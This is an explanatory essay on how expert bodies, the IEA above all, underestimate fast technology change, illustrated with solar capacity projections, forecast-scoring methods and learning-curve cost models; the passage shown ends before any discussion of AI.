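# Status quo extrapolation in expert technology assessments: the record, and what it implies for AI policy

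## Forecasts, projections and scenarios, and the ways each can be wrong

Status quo extrapolation means forecasting that a quantity will stay at its present level or keep growing by its present yearly amount. Critics have accused many expert bodies of it, usually after a technology spread or improved much faster than in the official figures. The accusation raises the general question of whether experts expect too little change when they assess a technology.

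Many people use such assessments to plan. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), a federal statistics agency, must by law publish an energy outlook every year. Federal, state and local governments, companies and trade associations use its numbers, according to the EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026). National academies convene committees of scientists to advise governments. Industry groups draw up roadmaps of what a technology such as a chip should be able to do in ten years, and suppliers invest accordingly.

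Researchers also survey panels of specialists. Structured procedures for getting specialists' estimates, usually with ranges, are called expert elicitation. One old example is Delphi, a questionnaire meant to bring a panel to a well-informed consensus. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) traces it to the RAND Corporation, which proposed it in the 1950s to forecast how technology would affect war. In forecasting tournaments, anyone can answer questions about what will happen by a set date, and the organizers score the answers. People with unusually accurate records in these tournaments are called superforecasters.

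### What can be scored

A forecast describes what its author expects to happen. A projection describes what follows if stated assumptions hold. A scenario is one possible course of events, which its author does not claim is likely. Usage varies considerably. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, allows "projection" to cover any description of the future and the path to it. But under the IPCC's *Definitions and Role of Scenarios*, a projection becomes a forecast once someone calls it "most likely".

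Only a forecast can be scored without dispute. If an agency forecasts 40 and the outcome is 138, the agency was wrong, but if it projected 40, it can reply that its assumptions did not come true. The US National Academies accept that reply for official population projections, which they consider valid even when the assumptions fail, unless somebody made a computational error. This logic is sound, but it makes a projection almost impossible to get wrong.

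Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, explain where the difficulty comes from. An airline projects its earnings for a 2% rise in travel and for a 5% rise, and travel then rises by 3%, for which it had no projection. The gap between a projection and the outcome now has two parts:

observed deviation = model calibration error + scenario specification error

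The calibration error is the projection minus what the airline would have earned had travel risen by 2% as assumed. The specification error is that hypothetical figure minus what the airline actually earned. In an invented example, the model projects that the airline will earn $100 million if travel rises by 2%, and the airline earns exactly $100 million. If it would have earned only $90 million with a 2% rise, the projection was $10 million too high, and the error didn't show because travel rose by more than 2% and made up the difference.

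Nobody observes the $90 million, but Howerton and Lessler propose estimating such outcomes from places where conditions differed. If American states ended up with different vaccination rates, for instance, a statistician can estimate how many hospitalizations a state would have had at the rate its modelers assumed. Scoring only the scenarios that came close to what happened is simpler, but they advise this only when nothing better is possible. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* assesses both how plausible the scenarios were and how well the models performed. A national energy outlook covers one country with one history, so there is much less to compare.

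Some critics reject the distinction between projections and forecasts. The demographer Nathan Keyfitz thought that official forecasters call their work projections to protect themselves, which leaves the responsibility with the user. In *Can Knowledge Improve Forecasts?*, Keyfitz (1982) points out that users cannot derive the published numbers from the assumptions, because agencies state the assumptions vaguely or not at all. Users treat the numbers as forecasts anyway, so he scored them as forecasts. Briggs (2014), in *A Scenario Is A Projection Is A Forecast*, argues more bluntly that a modeler cannot excuse a bad forecast by saying it was a projection.

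In 2026 the EIA renamed its central case from the "Reference case" to the "Counterfactual Baseline" and warned readers not to regard it as the most likely of the cases. Yet the agency also publishes a Retrospective comparing its old projections with what happened, which seems right. Even if a model was sound given its assumptions, people who planned by its numbers may have gone wrong, and what the agency called those numbers hardly matters to them. So it is fair to score a projection as a forecast where users had to rely on it as one, provided the scorer says so and then checks whether the model or the assumption failed.

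### Three simple extrapolations

A quantity starts at 10 and grows by 3, or 30%, in its first year. What will it be after ten years?

Suppose a quantity grows from 10 to 13 in the first year, and the forecast is for its value ten years after the start. A no-change forecast repeats the latest value, which gives 10 if it is made at the start and 13 if it is made after the first year. Linear extrapolation adds the same amount each year, which gives 10 + 10 × 3 = 40. Exponential extrapolation multiplies by the same factor each year, which gives 10 × 1.3¹⁰, or about 138.

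| Year | No change | Linear | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 13 | 13 |
| 2 | 10 | 16 | 16.9 |
| 5 | 10 | 25 | 37.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 40 | 137.9 |

The linear and exponential figures are so close after two years that ordinary noise in the data could hide the difference, but after ten years they differ by a factor of more than three.

A logarithmic scale makes the disagreement easier to see. Equal distances on it represent equal ratios, so 10 to 100 takes up as much room as 100 to 1,000. Exponential growth appears as a straight line, because the value is multiplied by the same 1.3 every year. The linear forecast flattens, because adding 3 to 10 is growth of 30%, but adding 3 to 37, as happens in the tenth year, is growth of about 8%. Somebody who extends a fast exponential trend by equal yearly amounts is therefore forecasting a steep slowdown in the growth rate,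 perhaps without noticing.

"Business as usual" can therefore mean that the level, the yearly increase or the growth rate stays the same. The International Energy Agency's *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) makes a similar point, that where new technologies are already spreading at scale, business as usual would mean that the change continues and in some cases speeds up. A single document can use more than one of these meanings. In one of the US Energy Information Administration's 2026 cases, the capital cost of zero-carbon power technologies stays at its 2025 level throughout the projection, while in another the stock of AI servers grows exponentially until 2050.

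Forecasters can choose from many other curves. In a damped trend, each increase is smaller than the last. If each year's increase is nine-tenths of the one before, the quantity in the example reaches about 29.5 after ten years. Under Wright's law, unit cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, however long the doubling takes. At 20% per doubling, an item that cost 100 costs 80 after one doubling and 64 after two. Tsai and colleagues note that success in trend extrapolation depends on picking a suitable curve, and that no forecasting method is generally accepted as the best.

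### A surprised forecaster is not a broken trend

Suppose a quantity has been growing by 30% a year, and a panel forecasts that it will reach 40. Growth continues at the same rate, and the quantity reaches 138. The panel failed to follow a trend that continued, an error that requires no discontinuity. The panel will still be surprised, and people may well speak of a revolution.

Now suppose another panel extends the 30% growth and forecasts 138, but growth stops in the fourth year and the quantity ends at 22. This is a trend break, meaning a departure from the earlier trend too large to be ordinary variation. A trend break can also be upward, as it would have been if the quantity had reached 1,000. The panel extended the earlier trend correctly but did not foresee that it would end.

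People often confuse failing to follow a trend with failing to anticipate a break in it, but the two errors need different remedies. Forecasters who make the first error should extrapolate more boldly. Doing so won't help them anticipate a break, and it will make their forecasts worse if the trend breaks downward.

Birth rate forecasts can be wrong by missing a trend or by extending it past a turning point. Keyfitz (1982), in *Global Prospects for Population Growth and Distribution*, relates that fertility in many of today's rich countries fell without interruption from about 1870 to 1935, and could be forecast by assuming that last year's decline would repeat itself. A demographer in 1900 who expected births to hold level would have missed the decline. Extending the decline in 1935, after that method had worked for 65 years, would have been badly wrong, because some two decades of rapid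 natural increase began in the 1940s, and the decline resumed only in the 1960s. Keyfitz concedes that the methods demographers actually use, including his own, extrapolate past trends and cannot anticipate turning points.

Anyone who claims a trend break should therefore specify the quantity, the years and the scale used to define the trend. In the example, the yearly increase grows from 3 in the first year to nearly 32 in the tenth. This looks like a sudden take-off on an ordinary chart but is a straight line on a logarithmic one. One can check for a break by taking the data available on the day of the forecast and extending a curve that already fitted them. If the curve would have landed near the outcome, the trend continued and the forecaster failed to project it. This check matters most for solar projections and expert forecasts of AI.

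### Scoring numbers and probabilities

For a forecast of a quantity, the signed error shows the direction of the mistake. Keilman (1998) uses the percentage error,

PE = (forecast − observation) × 100 / observation,

so a positive value means that the forecast was too high. A forecast of 40 for an outcome of 138 has an error of −71%. Swap the numbers and it is +245%, though both forecasts are off by the same factor. An underestimate of a positive quantity can never be worse than −100%, while an overestimate has no limit, so an average of percentage errors can easily mislead. Comparing the logarithms of forecast and outcome cures this.

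The direction of forecast errors is also a separate matter from their size, and the National Academies distinguish the two in their work on population projections. If one forecast is 50% too high and another is 50% too low, their average signed error is zero, even though both are poor.

A forecast can be too high and still predict too little change. If a cost stands at 100, an agency forecasts 80 and the cost falls to 40, the forecast was 100% too high, but it predicted a fall of 20 when the actual fall was 60. Experts expected too little change if their forecast fell between the starting value and the outcome.

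Many experts give probabilities instead of quantities, and a single probability is hard to call wrong. If somebody gives a breakthrough a 30% chance and it happens, was that a bad forecast? One test is calibration: of all the events to which a forecaster gives 30%, about 30% should occur. Another is the Brier score, which goes back to Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that meteorologists had argued over verification for more than half a century, in large part because they could not agree on a scale of goodness. In its usual form today the score is

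Brier score = average of (p − y)²,

where p is the probability given and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Giving 70% to something that happens scores 0.09, and giving 70% to something that does not scores 0.49.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing one case from another, by answering every question with the correct base rate. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a reference class, meaning the set of past cases similar enough to the present one to count. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) splits the Brier score into three parts: uncertainty, which depends on how often the event occurs and which no forecaster can change; reliability, which is calibration; and resolution, which improves as a forecaster sorts events more finely. The paper also mentions the usual baseline, a "lazy" forecaster whom others have to beat.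 For quantities, the baseline is often a forecast of no change.

Forecasters can score well on rare events just by quoting the base rate. If the base rate is b, always answering b gives an expected Brier score (lower is better) of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for events that happen half the time but only 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions of each kind. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly and answers 50% on the other questions scores about 0.125, compared with about 0.149 for answering the base rate on everything. A forecaster who only quotes the base rate on rare events could get the same 0.024 improvement by sorting the even-odds questions into calibrated groups of 72% and 28%. A good average score in a tournament is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster can predict a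 trend break.

### Misses, false alarms and the empty cells

Counting right and wrong forecasts is often a clearer way to assess forecasts of sharp changes. A miss is a sharp change that happened but that nobody on the panel forecast. A false alarm is a sharp change that the panel forecast but that did not happen by the stated date. These two errors and the two ways of being right make up a two-by-two table. The numbers in this table come from the tornado forecasts that J. P. Finley published in 1884, with a tornado as the sharp change.

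| | Change happened | Change did not happen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change forecast | Hit (a): 28 | False alarm (b): 72 | 100 |
| Change not forecast | Miss (c): 23 | Correct negative (d): 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

*The Finley Affair* (Murphy 1996) recounts that Finley reported more than 95% of his tornado forecasts had been correct, and that criticism followed within six months. The table gives 96.6%, a figure that the Developmental Testbed Center's *Verification Statistics for Binary Categorical Forecasts* uses to warn about accuracy scores for rare events. Someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time, because tornadoes occurred in only 1.8% of cases. Training slides from the University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (2018) write this base rate as (a + c)/n.

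Finley's 23 misses were 45% of the tornadoes that struck, c/(a + c), which is a very poor result, but less than 1% of the occasions on which he forecast no tornado, c/(c + d). Both figures are correct, and a list of the 23 missed tornadoes would not be enough to calculate either.

Collections of embarrassing expert forecasts are lists of that kind. They fill only cell c, and collections of failed predictions of revolution fill only cell b. Cell d is the hardest to fill, because hardly anyone writes about a panel that expected little change and was right. To score technology forecasts, somebody also has to decide how large a change counts as sharp and by what date, a problem that mostly doesn't arise with tornadoes. Anyone who decides this after seeing the outcomes can move cases between cells at will.

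Suppose a critic finds ten cases in which a panel forecast no sharp change but one occurred. If the panel made 20 such forecasts, half of them failed and a planner should stop relying on it, but if it made 1,000, it was right 99% of the time.

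## Projections that hold policy fixed: the International Energy Agency and solar power

Critics have accused the International Energy Agency (IEA) of status quo extrapolation perhaps more often than any other expert body, mostly over solar power. The IEA is an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly wealthy countries, and is separate from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). Its annual World Energy Outlook looks two decades or more ahead. In edition after edition, the main scenario projected that the amount of solar capacity installed each year would stay roughly the same, or sometimes fall, but it kept rising.

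The dispute is about yearly additions of solar capacity, measured in gigawatts (GW). Total capacity still grows when additions are flat, so projecting constant additions means projecting linear growth in total capacity.

### How fixed policy leads to a flat line

All the scenarios in the 2025 Outlook assume the same economic growth and population, according to the IEA's *Context and scenario design*. They differ in what governments do and in how easily new technologies spread. The Current Policies Scenario includes only policies already in place and generally makes cautious assumptions about how fast new technologies spread. The Stated Policies Scenario adds measures that governments have formally proposed but not yet adopted, and assumes lower barriers to new technologies. A third kind of scenario starts from a goal, such as net zero emissions by 2050, and works backwards to what the world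 would have to do to reach it.

For most of the years in dispute, the agency's main scenario was the New Policies Scenario, which preceded the Stated Policies Scenario. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, by the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, describes it as a more or less constant policy environment, in which governments renew current policies that would otherwise expire. It also plots projected solar additions under three scenarios. In the 2017 edition, additions in 2040 were nearly twice as high if governments renewed their policies as if they let them lapse. More aggressive policies roughly doubled additions again. Koomey concluded that the agency treats policy as the main driver of solar growth, and perhaps the only one. If so, nothing in its projections would make additions rise while policy stays constant.

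This puzzled Koomey because solar panels have become 20–25% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production. Two decades of installing 100 GW a year would therefore make them much cheaper, and buyers should then want more. He also didn't see why, if policy alone had caused a decade of exponential growth, the same policies would suddenly cause no growth.

A possible answer to the second question is that governments seem to have been closer to spending a fixed sum on solar each year than to subsidizing a fixed number of gigawatts. Subsidizing a fixed number of gigawatts keeps annual additions constant for as long as the policy lasts, but a fixed sum buys more gigawatts as prices fall. *How have the IEA's renewable forecasts changed?* (Evans, 2016) reports that analysts at Bloomberg New Energy Finance described the years since 2011 as "spend the same, install more".

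Koomey suspected that the IEA's model contained arbitrary ceilings on the share of wind and solar power. Koomey and colleagues had earlier found three levels of such ceilings in the EIA's model, and these held wind back even under high carbon taxes. For the IEA, the ceilings were a conjecture, and Koomey admitted that it was unclear why one would take effect in the first year of every projection.

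Other critics blamed the agency's cost figures. Christian Breyer, a professor of solar economy at what is now LUT University in Finland, told Evans that the agency's capital costs were 20–30% too high. Tim Buckley, an energy finance analyst, expected the cost of solar systems to fall by 5–10% a year, where the agency assumed 4%. Some later evidence supports this view. In 2020 the agency updated its assumptions about the cost of financing wind and solar projects, and its growth figures rose significantly (Evans 2021, *'Exceptional new normal'*). This update corrected an economic input and did not require any government to change its policy.

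### Projected and actual gigawatts

Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, made the comparison famous with a graph. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why does the IEA always underestimate solar energy's rapid growth* (2017) describes an early version, which drew on 13 editions of the Outlook. A thick black line shows actual solar installations climbing steeply. A thin line for each edition's projection starts from the latest, higher figure and then runs flat. Hoekstra found that in every edition since 2002, the IEA had assumed that the sector "would hardly grow or even contract".

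The table sets five editions beside what happened.

| Edition and scenario | Projection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 180 GW of solar in total by 2024 | Reached by January 2015; over 2,000 GW by the end of 2024 |
| 2015, New Policies | 144 GW of renewables added a year through 2040 | Almost 165 GW in 2016, 280 GW in 2020, 800 GW in 2025 |
| 2018, New Policies | Solar additions falling to 90 GW a year by 2035 | 605 GW in 2025 |
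| 2022, Net Zero | Solar additions peaking at 657 GW a year in 2040 | 605 GW in 2025 |
| 2025, Current Policies | Solar additions staying near 540 GW a year | 605 GW in 2025 |

The 2010 comparison comes from a study by LUT University and the Energy Watch Group, a network of scientists and parliamentarians. The trade magazine pv magazine reported the study in *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*. Its articles *IEA talks energy transition but still low balls future growth* and *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* give the projections from 2015 and 2018, and Mercom India's *Global Renewable Capacity to Reach 4,600 GW by 2030* gives the 2025 projection. The outcomes for 2025 are the agency's own figures, from IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) and, for solar, pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026).

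A rough check for renewables as a whole suggests that a failure to follow the existing trend can explain the error, without any upward break in that trend. Additions rose from 130 GW in 2014 to 153 GW in 2015, or by about 18%. Ten more years of growth at that rate would have given about 780 GW in 2025, very close to the actual 800 GW. The closeness is partly luck, since additions grew by only about 8% in 2016, and repeating that rate would have given about 325 GW in 2025. But either extrapolation would have been closer to the actual figure than the projected 144 GW.

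The errors in the thirteen editions in Hoekstra's graph are also not independent, because the same agency produced every edition with much the same method and repeated the same assumption each time. The editions are strong evidence that the method failed for solar, but weak evidence about how often expert bodies in general go wrong.

In *Paving the way towards a sustainable future or lagging behind?* (2025), Lopez, Keiner and Breyer of LUT University examined every edition of the *World Energy Outlook* from 1993 to 2022. The study, which they summarized in a column for pv magazine, found that projections of total energy demand had largely been accurate, while those of renewable electricity, and solar above all, had been far too low. In *Hits and Misses*, the political scientist Roger Pielke saw the same contrast in their published data. World energy demand rose almost in a straight line,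 interrupted by the financial crisis and the pandemic, so projecting similar increases each year worked well. That method gives projections that are too low when a quantity is multiplying, as solar power was.

The agency also sometimes expected too much change. Pielke notes that the editions of 2006 to 2008 projected a massive increase in coal power, and that by 2010 the agency had substantially reduced the projected increase. Its climate scenarios also projected much faster growth in nuclear power than occurred.

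The LUT researchers who wrote the study have a stake in the argument, because they have published their own scenario with 63.4 terawatts (TW) of solar capacity in 2050 (1 TW is 1,000 GW). That is about four times the 15.5 TW in the 2022 Net Zero scenario, the highest figure in any edition they examined. The world passed 3 TW in early 2026. To reach 63.4 TW by 2050, it would have to add about 2.4 TW a year on average, four times what it added in 2025. This doesn't affect the researchers' comparison of old projections with outcomes, which anyone can check, but their criticism that even the agency's most ambitious scenario has too little solar depends on their own forecast.

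The largest yearly addition they found in any edition was the 657 GW in the table, for 2040. The industry association SolarPower Europe counted 664 GW in 2025, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025*, but the world may not have passed the agency's maximum fifteen years early, because the two figures may use different ratings. Panels produce direct current (DC), and inverters turn it into alternating current (AC) for the grid. Developers usually install more panel capacity than inverter capacity, so the same solar farm has a higher DC figure than AC figure. A difference of 7 GW is meaningful only if both numbers use the same rating. Counts also vary widely between organizations. For all renewables in 2025, the IEA counts 800 GW and the International Renewable Energy Agency counts 692 GW, according to Technical Review Middle East's *Global renewable capacity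 surges to record 5,149GW*. The IEA's own count of 605 GW for solar is safer to compare with its projection. It is 8% below the maximum, which is still remarkable because the agency's most ambitious scenario didn't reach that level until 2040.

### Is a scenario a forecast?

The agency replies that none of its scenarios is a forecast. In 2015, when a journalist asked about the low solar figures, its executive director, Fatih Birol, said that the agency looks at the government support in place on the day it makes the projections, and that the numbers change if policies change.

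The argument resumed in 2019, when a group of scientists, investors and campaigners asked the agency to make a climate scenario the central one in the Outlook. Axios' *IEA's reports spark a metaphysical debate over the energy future* (2019) describes the dispute. The agency called its main scenario a "mirror reflecting policies" and said it had used the scenario to show how much more governments needed to do. Morgan Bazilian, a professor at the Colorado School of Mines, called the discussion "utterly confused". Hannah Daly, who had worked on the Outlook, thought it "utterly wrong" to blame the publication for policy inaction.

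The defenders are right that a minister who wants to know what today's laws will achieve needs a projection that holds those laws fixed. If the projection alarms the minister into changing the law, it has served its purpose, even though it will turn out to be wrong.

But the signers of the 2019 letter wrote that most users "interpret this scenario as the guiding one". The Bloomberg columnist Liam Denning argued that investors use the Outlook as a roadmap for power plants, pipelines and oil fields that last for decades. pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) called it "perhaps the world's most respected energy forecast". Five years later, RMI's *Five Takeaways from the Latest Global Energy Analysis* reported that many readers were still asking which scenario was most likely.

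The agency encouraged this. In *Committed to a secure and sustainable energy future for all*, his reply to the 2019 letter, Birol wrote that nobody else produced such regular analysis of where the energy system and emissions "are headed". The 2024 edition, as quoted in Carbon Brief's *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030*, described the Stated Policies Scenario as "the prevailing direction of travel for the energy system". In the 2015 answer where he explained that the numbers depend on policy, Birol also said that the agency's projections for hydropower and wind had been "on the dot". The agency can't reasonably take credit for those projections and also disown the inaccurate ones.

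Scoring the main scenario as a forecast is therefore fair, and Birol's defence suggests a way to tell whether the policy assumption or the model failed. If the only problem was that governments supported solar more strongly than the scenario assumed, the scenarios with strong climate policies should have projected solar about right or too high. Birol said in 2015 that they did. But by Pielke's reading of the LUT data, actual solar additions far exceeded those scenarios too. This happened even though governments on the whole did not do what those scenarios assumed. Nuclear power fell short of them, and world energy demand kept rising where they projected it would level off.

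It seems clear that the model underestimated solar power under a given set of policies. It's hard to say by how much, because some governments, China's in particular, may have backed solar more strongly than any scenario assumed, while doing less than assumed about everything else. Rerunning the old editions with the policies that governments actually adopted would separate the model's error from the error in the policy assumptions.

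The Trump administration also criticized the IEA for projecting a decline in demand for fossil fuels, and in July 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, threatened to pull the United States out of the agency if it didn't reform, according to Solar Daily. That November the agency brought back the Current Policies Scenario, which the Institute for Energy Research, an American think tank, says it had last published in 2019. That scenario again has solar additions staying at about their latest level. The Stated Policies Scenario in the same edition has solar energy use rising by 344% by 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA: Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030*.

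The 2026 Outlook keeps both scenarios. Evans (2026), in *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification*, objects that counting only policies already in force means assuming that all governments abandon their other plans. That is a valid objection to treating the Current Policies Scenario as neutral, but governments do sometimes abandon plans, and even laws. The IEA reports, for example, that the United States has cut its support for wind, solar and electric cars. Publishing both scenarios at least lets readers see how much the projections depend on the assumption about policy.

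### The five-year forecasts

The agency also publishes a yearly report on renewables, with figures for about the next five years that it calls forecasts. It can't defend them by saying that policy changed, because a forecaster is supposed to anticipate policy changes.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) also underestimated how much renewable capacity would be added in 2016. It forecast 132 GW in its 2013 report and 124 GW in its 2015 report, according to Evans's 2016 analysis, and 148 GW in October 2016. The IEA's *Solar PV grew faster than any other fuel in 2016* puts the actual figure at almost 165 GW, so even the October forecast was about 10% too low. The October report also forecast that annual additions would fall from a record 153 GW in 2015 to 134 GW in 2017 and 131 GW in 2018.

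The agency knew about the problem. In 2015 it began publishing an "accelerated case" alongside its main forecast, and in the 2016 report this case was 29% higher than the main one. Paolo Frankl, who headed the agency's renewables division, told journalists that flat growth was not the only possibility.

In May 2021 the agency raised its forecast for wind and solar again, by more than 25% from six months earlier. The world had added 280 GW of renewables in 2020, 45% more than the year before. The agency expected this "exceptional" level to become the "new normal" for the next two years, so its higher forecast again showed annual additions staying flat.

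The agency forecast in 2020 that the world would add 1,092 GW of renewable capacity from 2022 to 2026. It raised that forecast to 1,496 GW in 2021 and about 1,920 GW in 2022, according to Gabbatiss (2022), in *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years*. By the agency's later figures, the world added roughly 690 GW in 2024 and 800 GW in 2025 and should add 733 GW in 2026. Those three years total more than 2,200 GW, which is about double the first five-year forecast and more than the highest.

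Policy changes explain part of this. The agency attributed the 2022 revision to high fuel prices and to new policies after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which it could hardly have foreseen in 2020. But in May 2021, its largest revision was for China, where more developers than expected were going ahead without subsidies. The agency had underestimated how well solar and wind could compete under the existing rules.

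The direction of the revisions is also a problem. A forecaster who expects to raise a forecast next year should raise it now, so revisions ought to go up about as often as down. In 2016 Buckley predicted that the agency would raise its renewables forecast again the following year. It did, raising its five-year forecast from 825 GW to about 1,000 GW.

### The fall in 2026

In November 2026 the agency forecast that the world would add 733 GW of renewable capacity that year, 11% less than in 2025, after 21 consecutive record years (Kizhakedath, 2026, *China Renewable Energy Market Forecast Cut by 13 Percent*). In its own review that spring, the agency had counted 23 record years. From January to September 2026, China added almost 55% less solar capacity than in the same months of 2025. Its government had replaced fixed electricity tariffs with competitive auctions in mid-2025, which made solar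 projects less profitable.

Part of the Chinese drop may reflect timing, since developers hurry to finish projects before a subsidy ends, as they did in China in 2020. 2026 should still be the second-highest year on record. Solar output should rise by around 600 terawatt-hours, about as much as in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*.

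Solar growth had been slowing before the fall. SolarPower Europe puts the growth in yearly additions at 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. Extending the 85% growth rate from 2023 would have produced a forecast of over 1,500 GW for 2025, more than twice the actual figure. In October 2025 the IEA had already lowered its expectations for China because of the auctions, Argus Media reported, though not by enough. A year later it cut its Chinese forecast by another 116 GW, or 13%.

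The 2026 slump in solar additions does little to vindicate the agency's two decades of flat projections. Evans had warned in 2016 that the flat forecast might one day prove right, because new technologies often spread exponentially at first and then more steadily. On direction alone, however, someone who predicted another record every year would have been right 21 times before being wrong once. The old projections were also wrong about the level. The 2018 edition had solar additions falling to 90 GW a year, but growth stopped at more than six times that, so the slump would not help a planner who had built a grid for 90 GW.

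The agency deserves some credit for emphasizing policy as a driver of solar power. Frankl said in 2016 that low costs did not mean renewables could survive without policy, given the rules of electricity markets. Ten years later, a change in those rules was enough to stop growth in the largest market, even though solar was by then very cheap. But this doesn't justify the agency's old flat projections, because a projection that holds policy fixed leaves out both increases and cuts in support.

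A flat forecast can turn out to be accurate only if it is set at the recent level, as the agency's latest one is. The agency expects 3.6 TW of new solar from 2026 to 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*), or 600 GW a year, almost exactly its count for 2025. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer expect the yearly market to reach 1,000 GW between 2025 and 2030, and perhaps 3,000 GW during the 2030s. If additions are still near 600 GW in 2030, the agency will have been right this time and its critics wrong.

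## Extrapolating a level or a rate: forecasts of energy costs

A common explanation for errors like the IEA's on solar power is that forecasters hold a level or a yearly amount constant when they should hold a percentage rate constant. Costs allow a broader test of this explanation than solar capacity does, because researchers have collected cost records for dozens of technologies and expert forecasts for some of them.

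The explanation needs a correction for falling costs, because linear extrapolation predicts a larger drop than exponential extrapolation does. If a device costs $100 this year and $90 next year, subtracting $10 every year makes it free after ten years, while subtracting 10% every year leaves a price of $35. Forecasters who expect too little change in a cost have usually held it level or used a percentage rate that is too low.

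### Cost per doubling and cost per year

Wright's law, which goes back to a 1936 study of airplane production, gives unit cost as

cost = a · x^(−b),

where x is cumulative production, a is the cost of the first unit and b sets how steeply the cost falls. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the fall per doubling, or learning rate, is

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b).

A learning rate of 20% corresponds to a b of about 0.32. After six doublings, cumulative production is 64 times its starting level, and the cost is 0.8⁶, or about 26%, of the original.

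Those six doublings take about 16 years if cumulative production grows by 30% a year, but about 44 years if it grows by 10%. Forecasting the cost in a given year therefore requires forecasting production as well, and if annual solar additions are forecast to stay flat but actually grow, the cost forecast will be too high. Suppose the world has 500 GW of solar panels and adds 100 GW a year. After 15 years it has 2,000 GW, which is two doublings, and at a 20% learning rate panels cost 64% of what they did. If the total had instead grown by 30% a year, they would cost 28%, so a modeler who assumed flat additions would publish a cost more than twice the true one, even with exactly the right learning rate.

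The main alternative to Wright's law is a generalized form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, regardless of production. (The original Moore's law was about the number of transistors on a chip.) *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) explains why the two are so hard to tell apart. For many products, cumulative production grows at a fairly steady percentage rate, so a fixed percentage fall in cost per doubling is also a fixed percentage fall per year. If cumulative production grows by 30% a year and cost falls by 20% with each doubling, for instance, cost falls by about 8% a year. The two laws performed similarly when Lafond and colleagues tested them on past data for 51 products and technologies, although the Wright's law forecasts used the actual later production figures, which a real forecaster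 would not have had.

### How fast the error grows

A percentage trend is not much use to a planner without some idea of how far off it may be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked this out for the version that depends only on time. They treat the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ.

The drift μ is the average yearly change, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper, and n is a random shock. Shocks accumulate, so a technology that has a bad year does not tend to return to its old line afterwards. The forecast therefore starts from the latest cost and adds the estimated drift once for each year ahead. Its expected squared error is

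E[(error / K)²] = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m),

where τ is the number of years ahead, m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift, and K is the estimated size of a typical yearly shock. The τ in the last bracket comes from future shocks piling up. The τ²/m comes from getting the drift slightly wrong, a mistake that grows with every year of the forecast. The fraction in front allows for the fact that K is also an estimate.

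Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks. On the line they fitted, a cost that falls by about 10% a year has yearly shocks of about 10% too. Putting that into the formula gives these typical errors, as the factor by which the forecast is too high or too low:

| Years ahead | Drift estimated from 5 yearly changes | Drift estimated from 20 yearly changes |
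|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 4.1 | 2.0 |

Based on 20 past changes in cost, the middle forecast for 20 years ahead is 14% of today's cost, and with a typical error, the outcome would fall between 7% and 26%. That range is wide, but a forecaster who assumed the cost would stay at today's level would be much further off.

To test the formula, they treated each possible past date as the present, estimated the drift from the five latest changes, and forecast every later year in the record, up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and Japanese beer. The errors grew much as the formula predicts, once they allowed for shocks in one year carrying over into the next. They kept several clear trend breaks in the data, and concluded that such breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting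 useless.

However, the test has a serious limitation. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of the 66 technologies they started with, including crude oil, refined sugar and nuclear electricity, because their costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount over the full record. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies would be dropped. The test therefore shows how well one can extend the trend of a technology that kept improving, which is easier than the task a planner faces.

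The figure of 53 out of 66 is also not a base rate for improvement, because the researchers used whatever cost records they could find. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that only a select group of technologies have had steadily falling costs, while the costs of the vast majority have stayed roughly constant after inflation. A forecast of no change in inflation-adjusted cost is right for that majority.

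### Experts against models

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested the simple models against specialists. They found six energy technologies that had both a record of actual costs and earlier expert elicitations. The elicitations in their database date from 2007 to 2016. They produced forecasts from four models, some based on Wright's law and some on Moore's, starting from various past years. They then compared both sets of forecasts with the costs observed in 2019, at most ten years later.

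The models' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile were much more likely than the experts' to contain the observed cost, and the models' median forecasts were closer to it for five of the six technologies. The experts' ranges also tend to be too narrow. In forecasts for 2030, covering ten technologies, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models, even though the experts' earlier ranges had often missed the observed cost.

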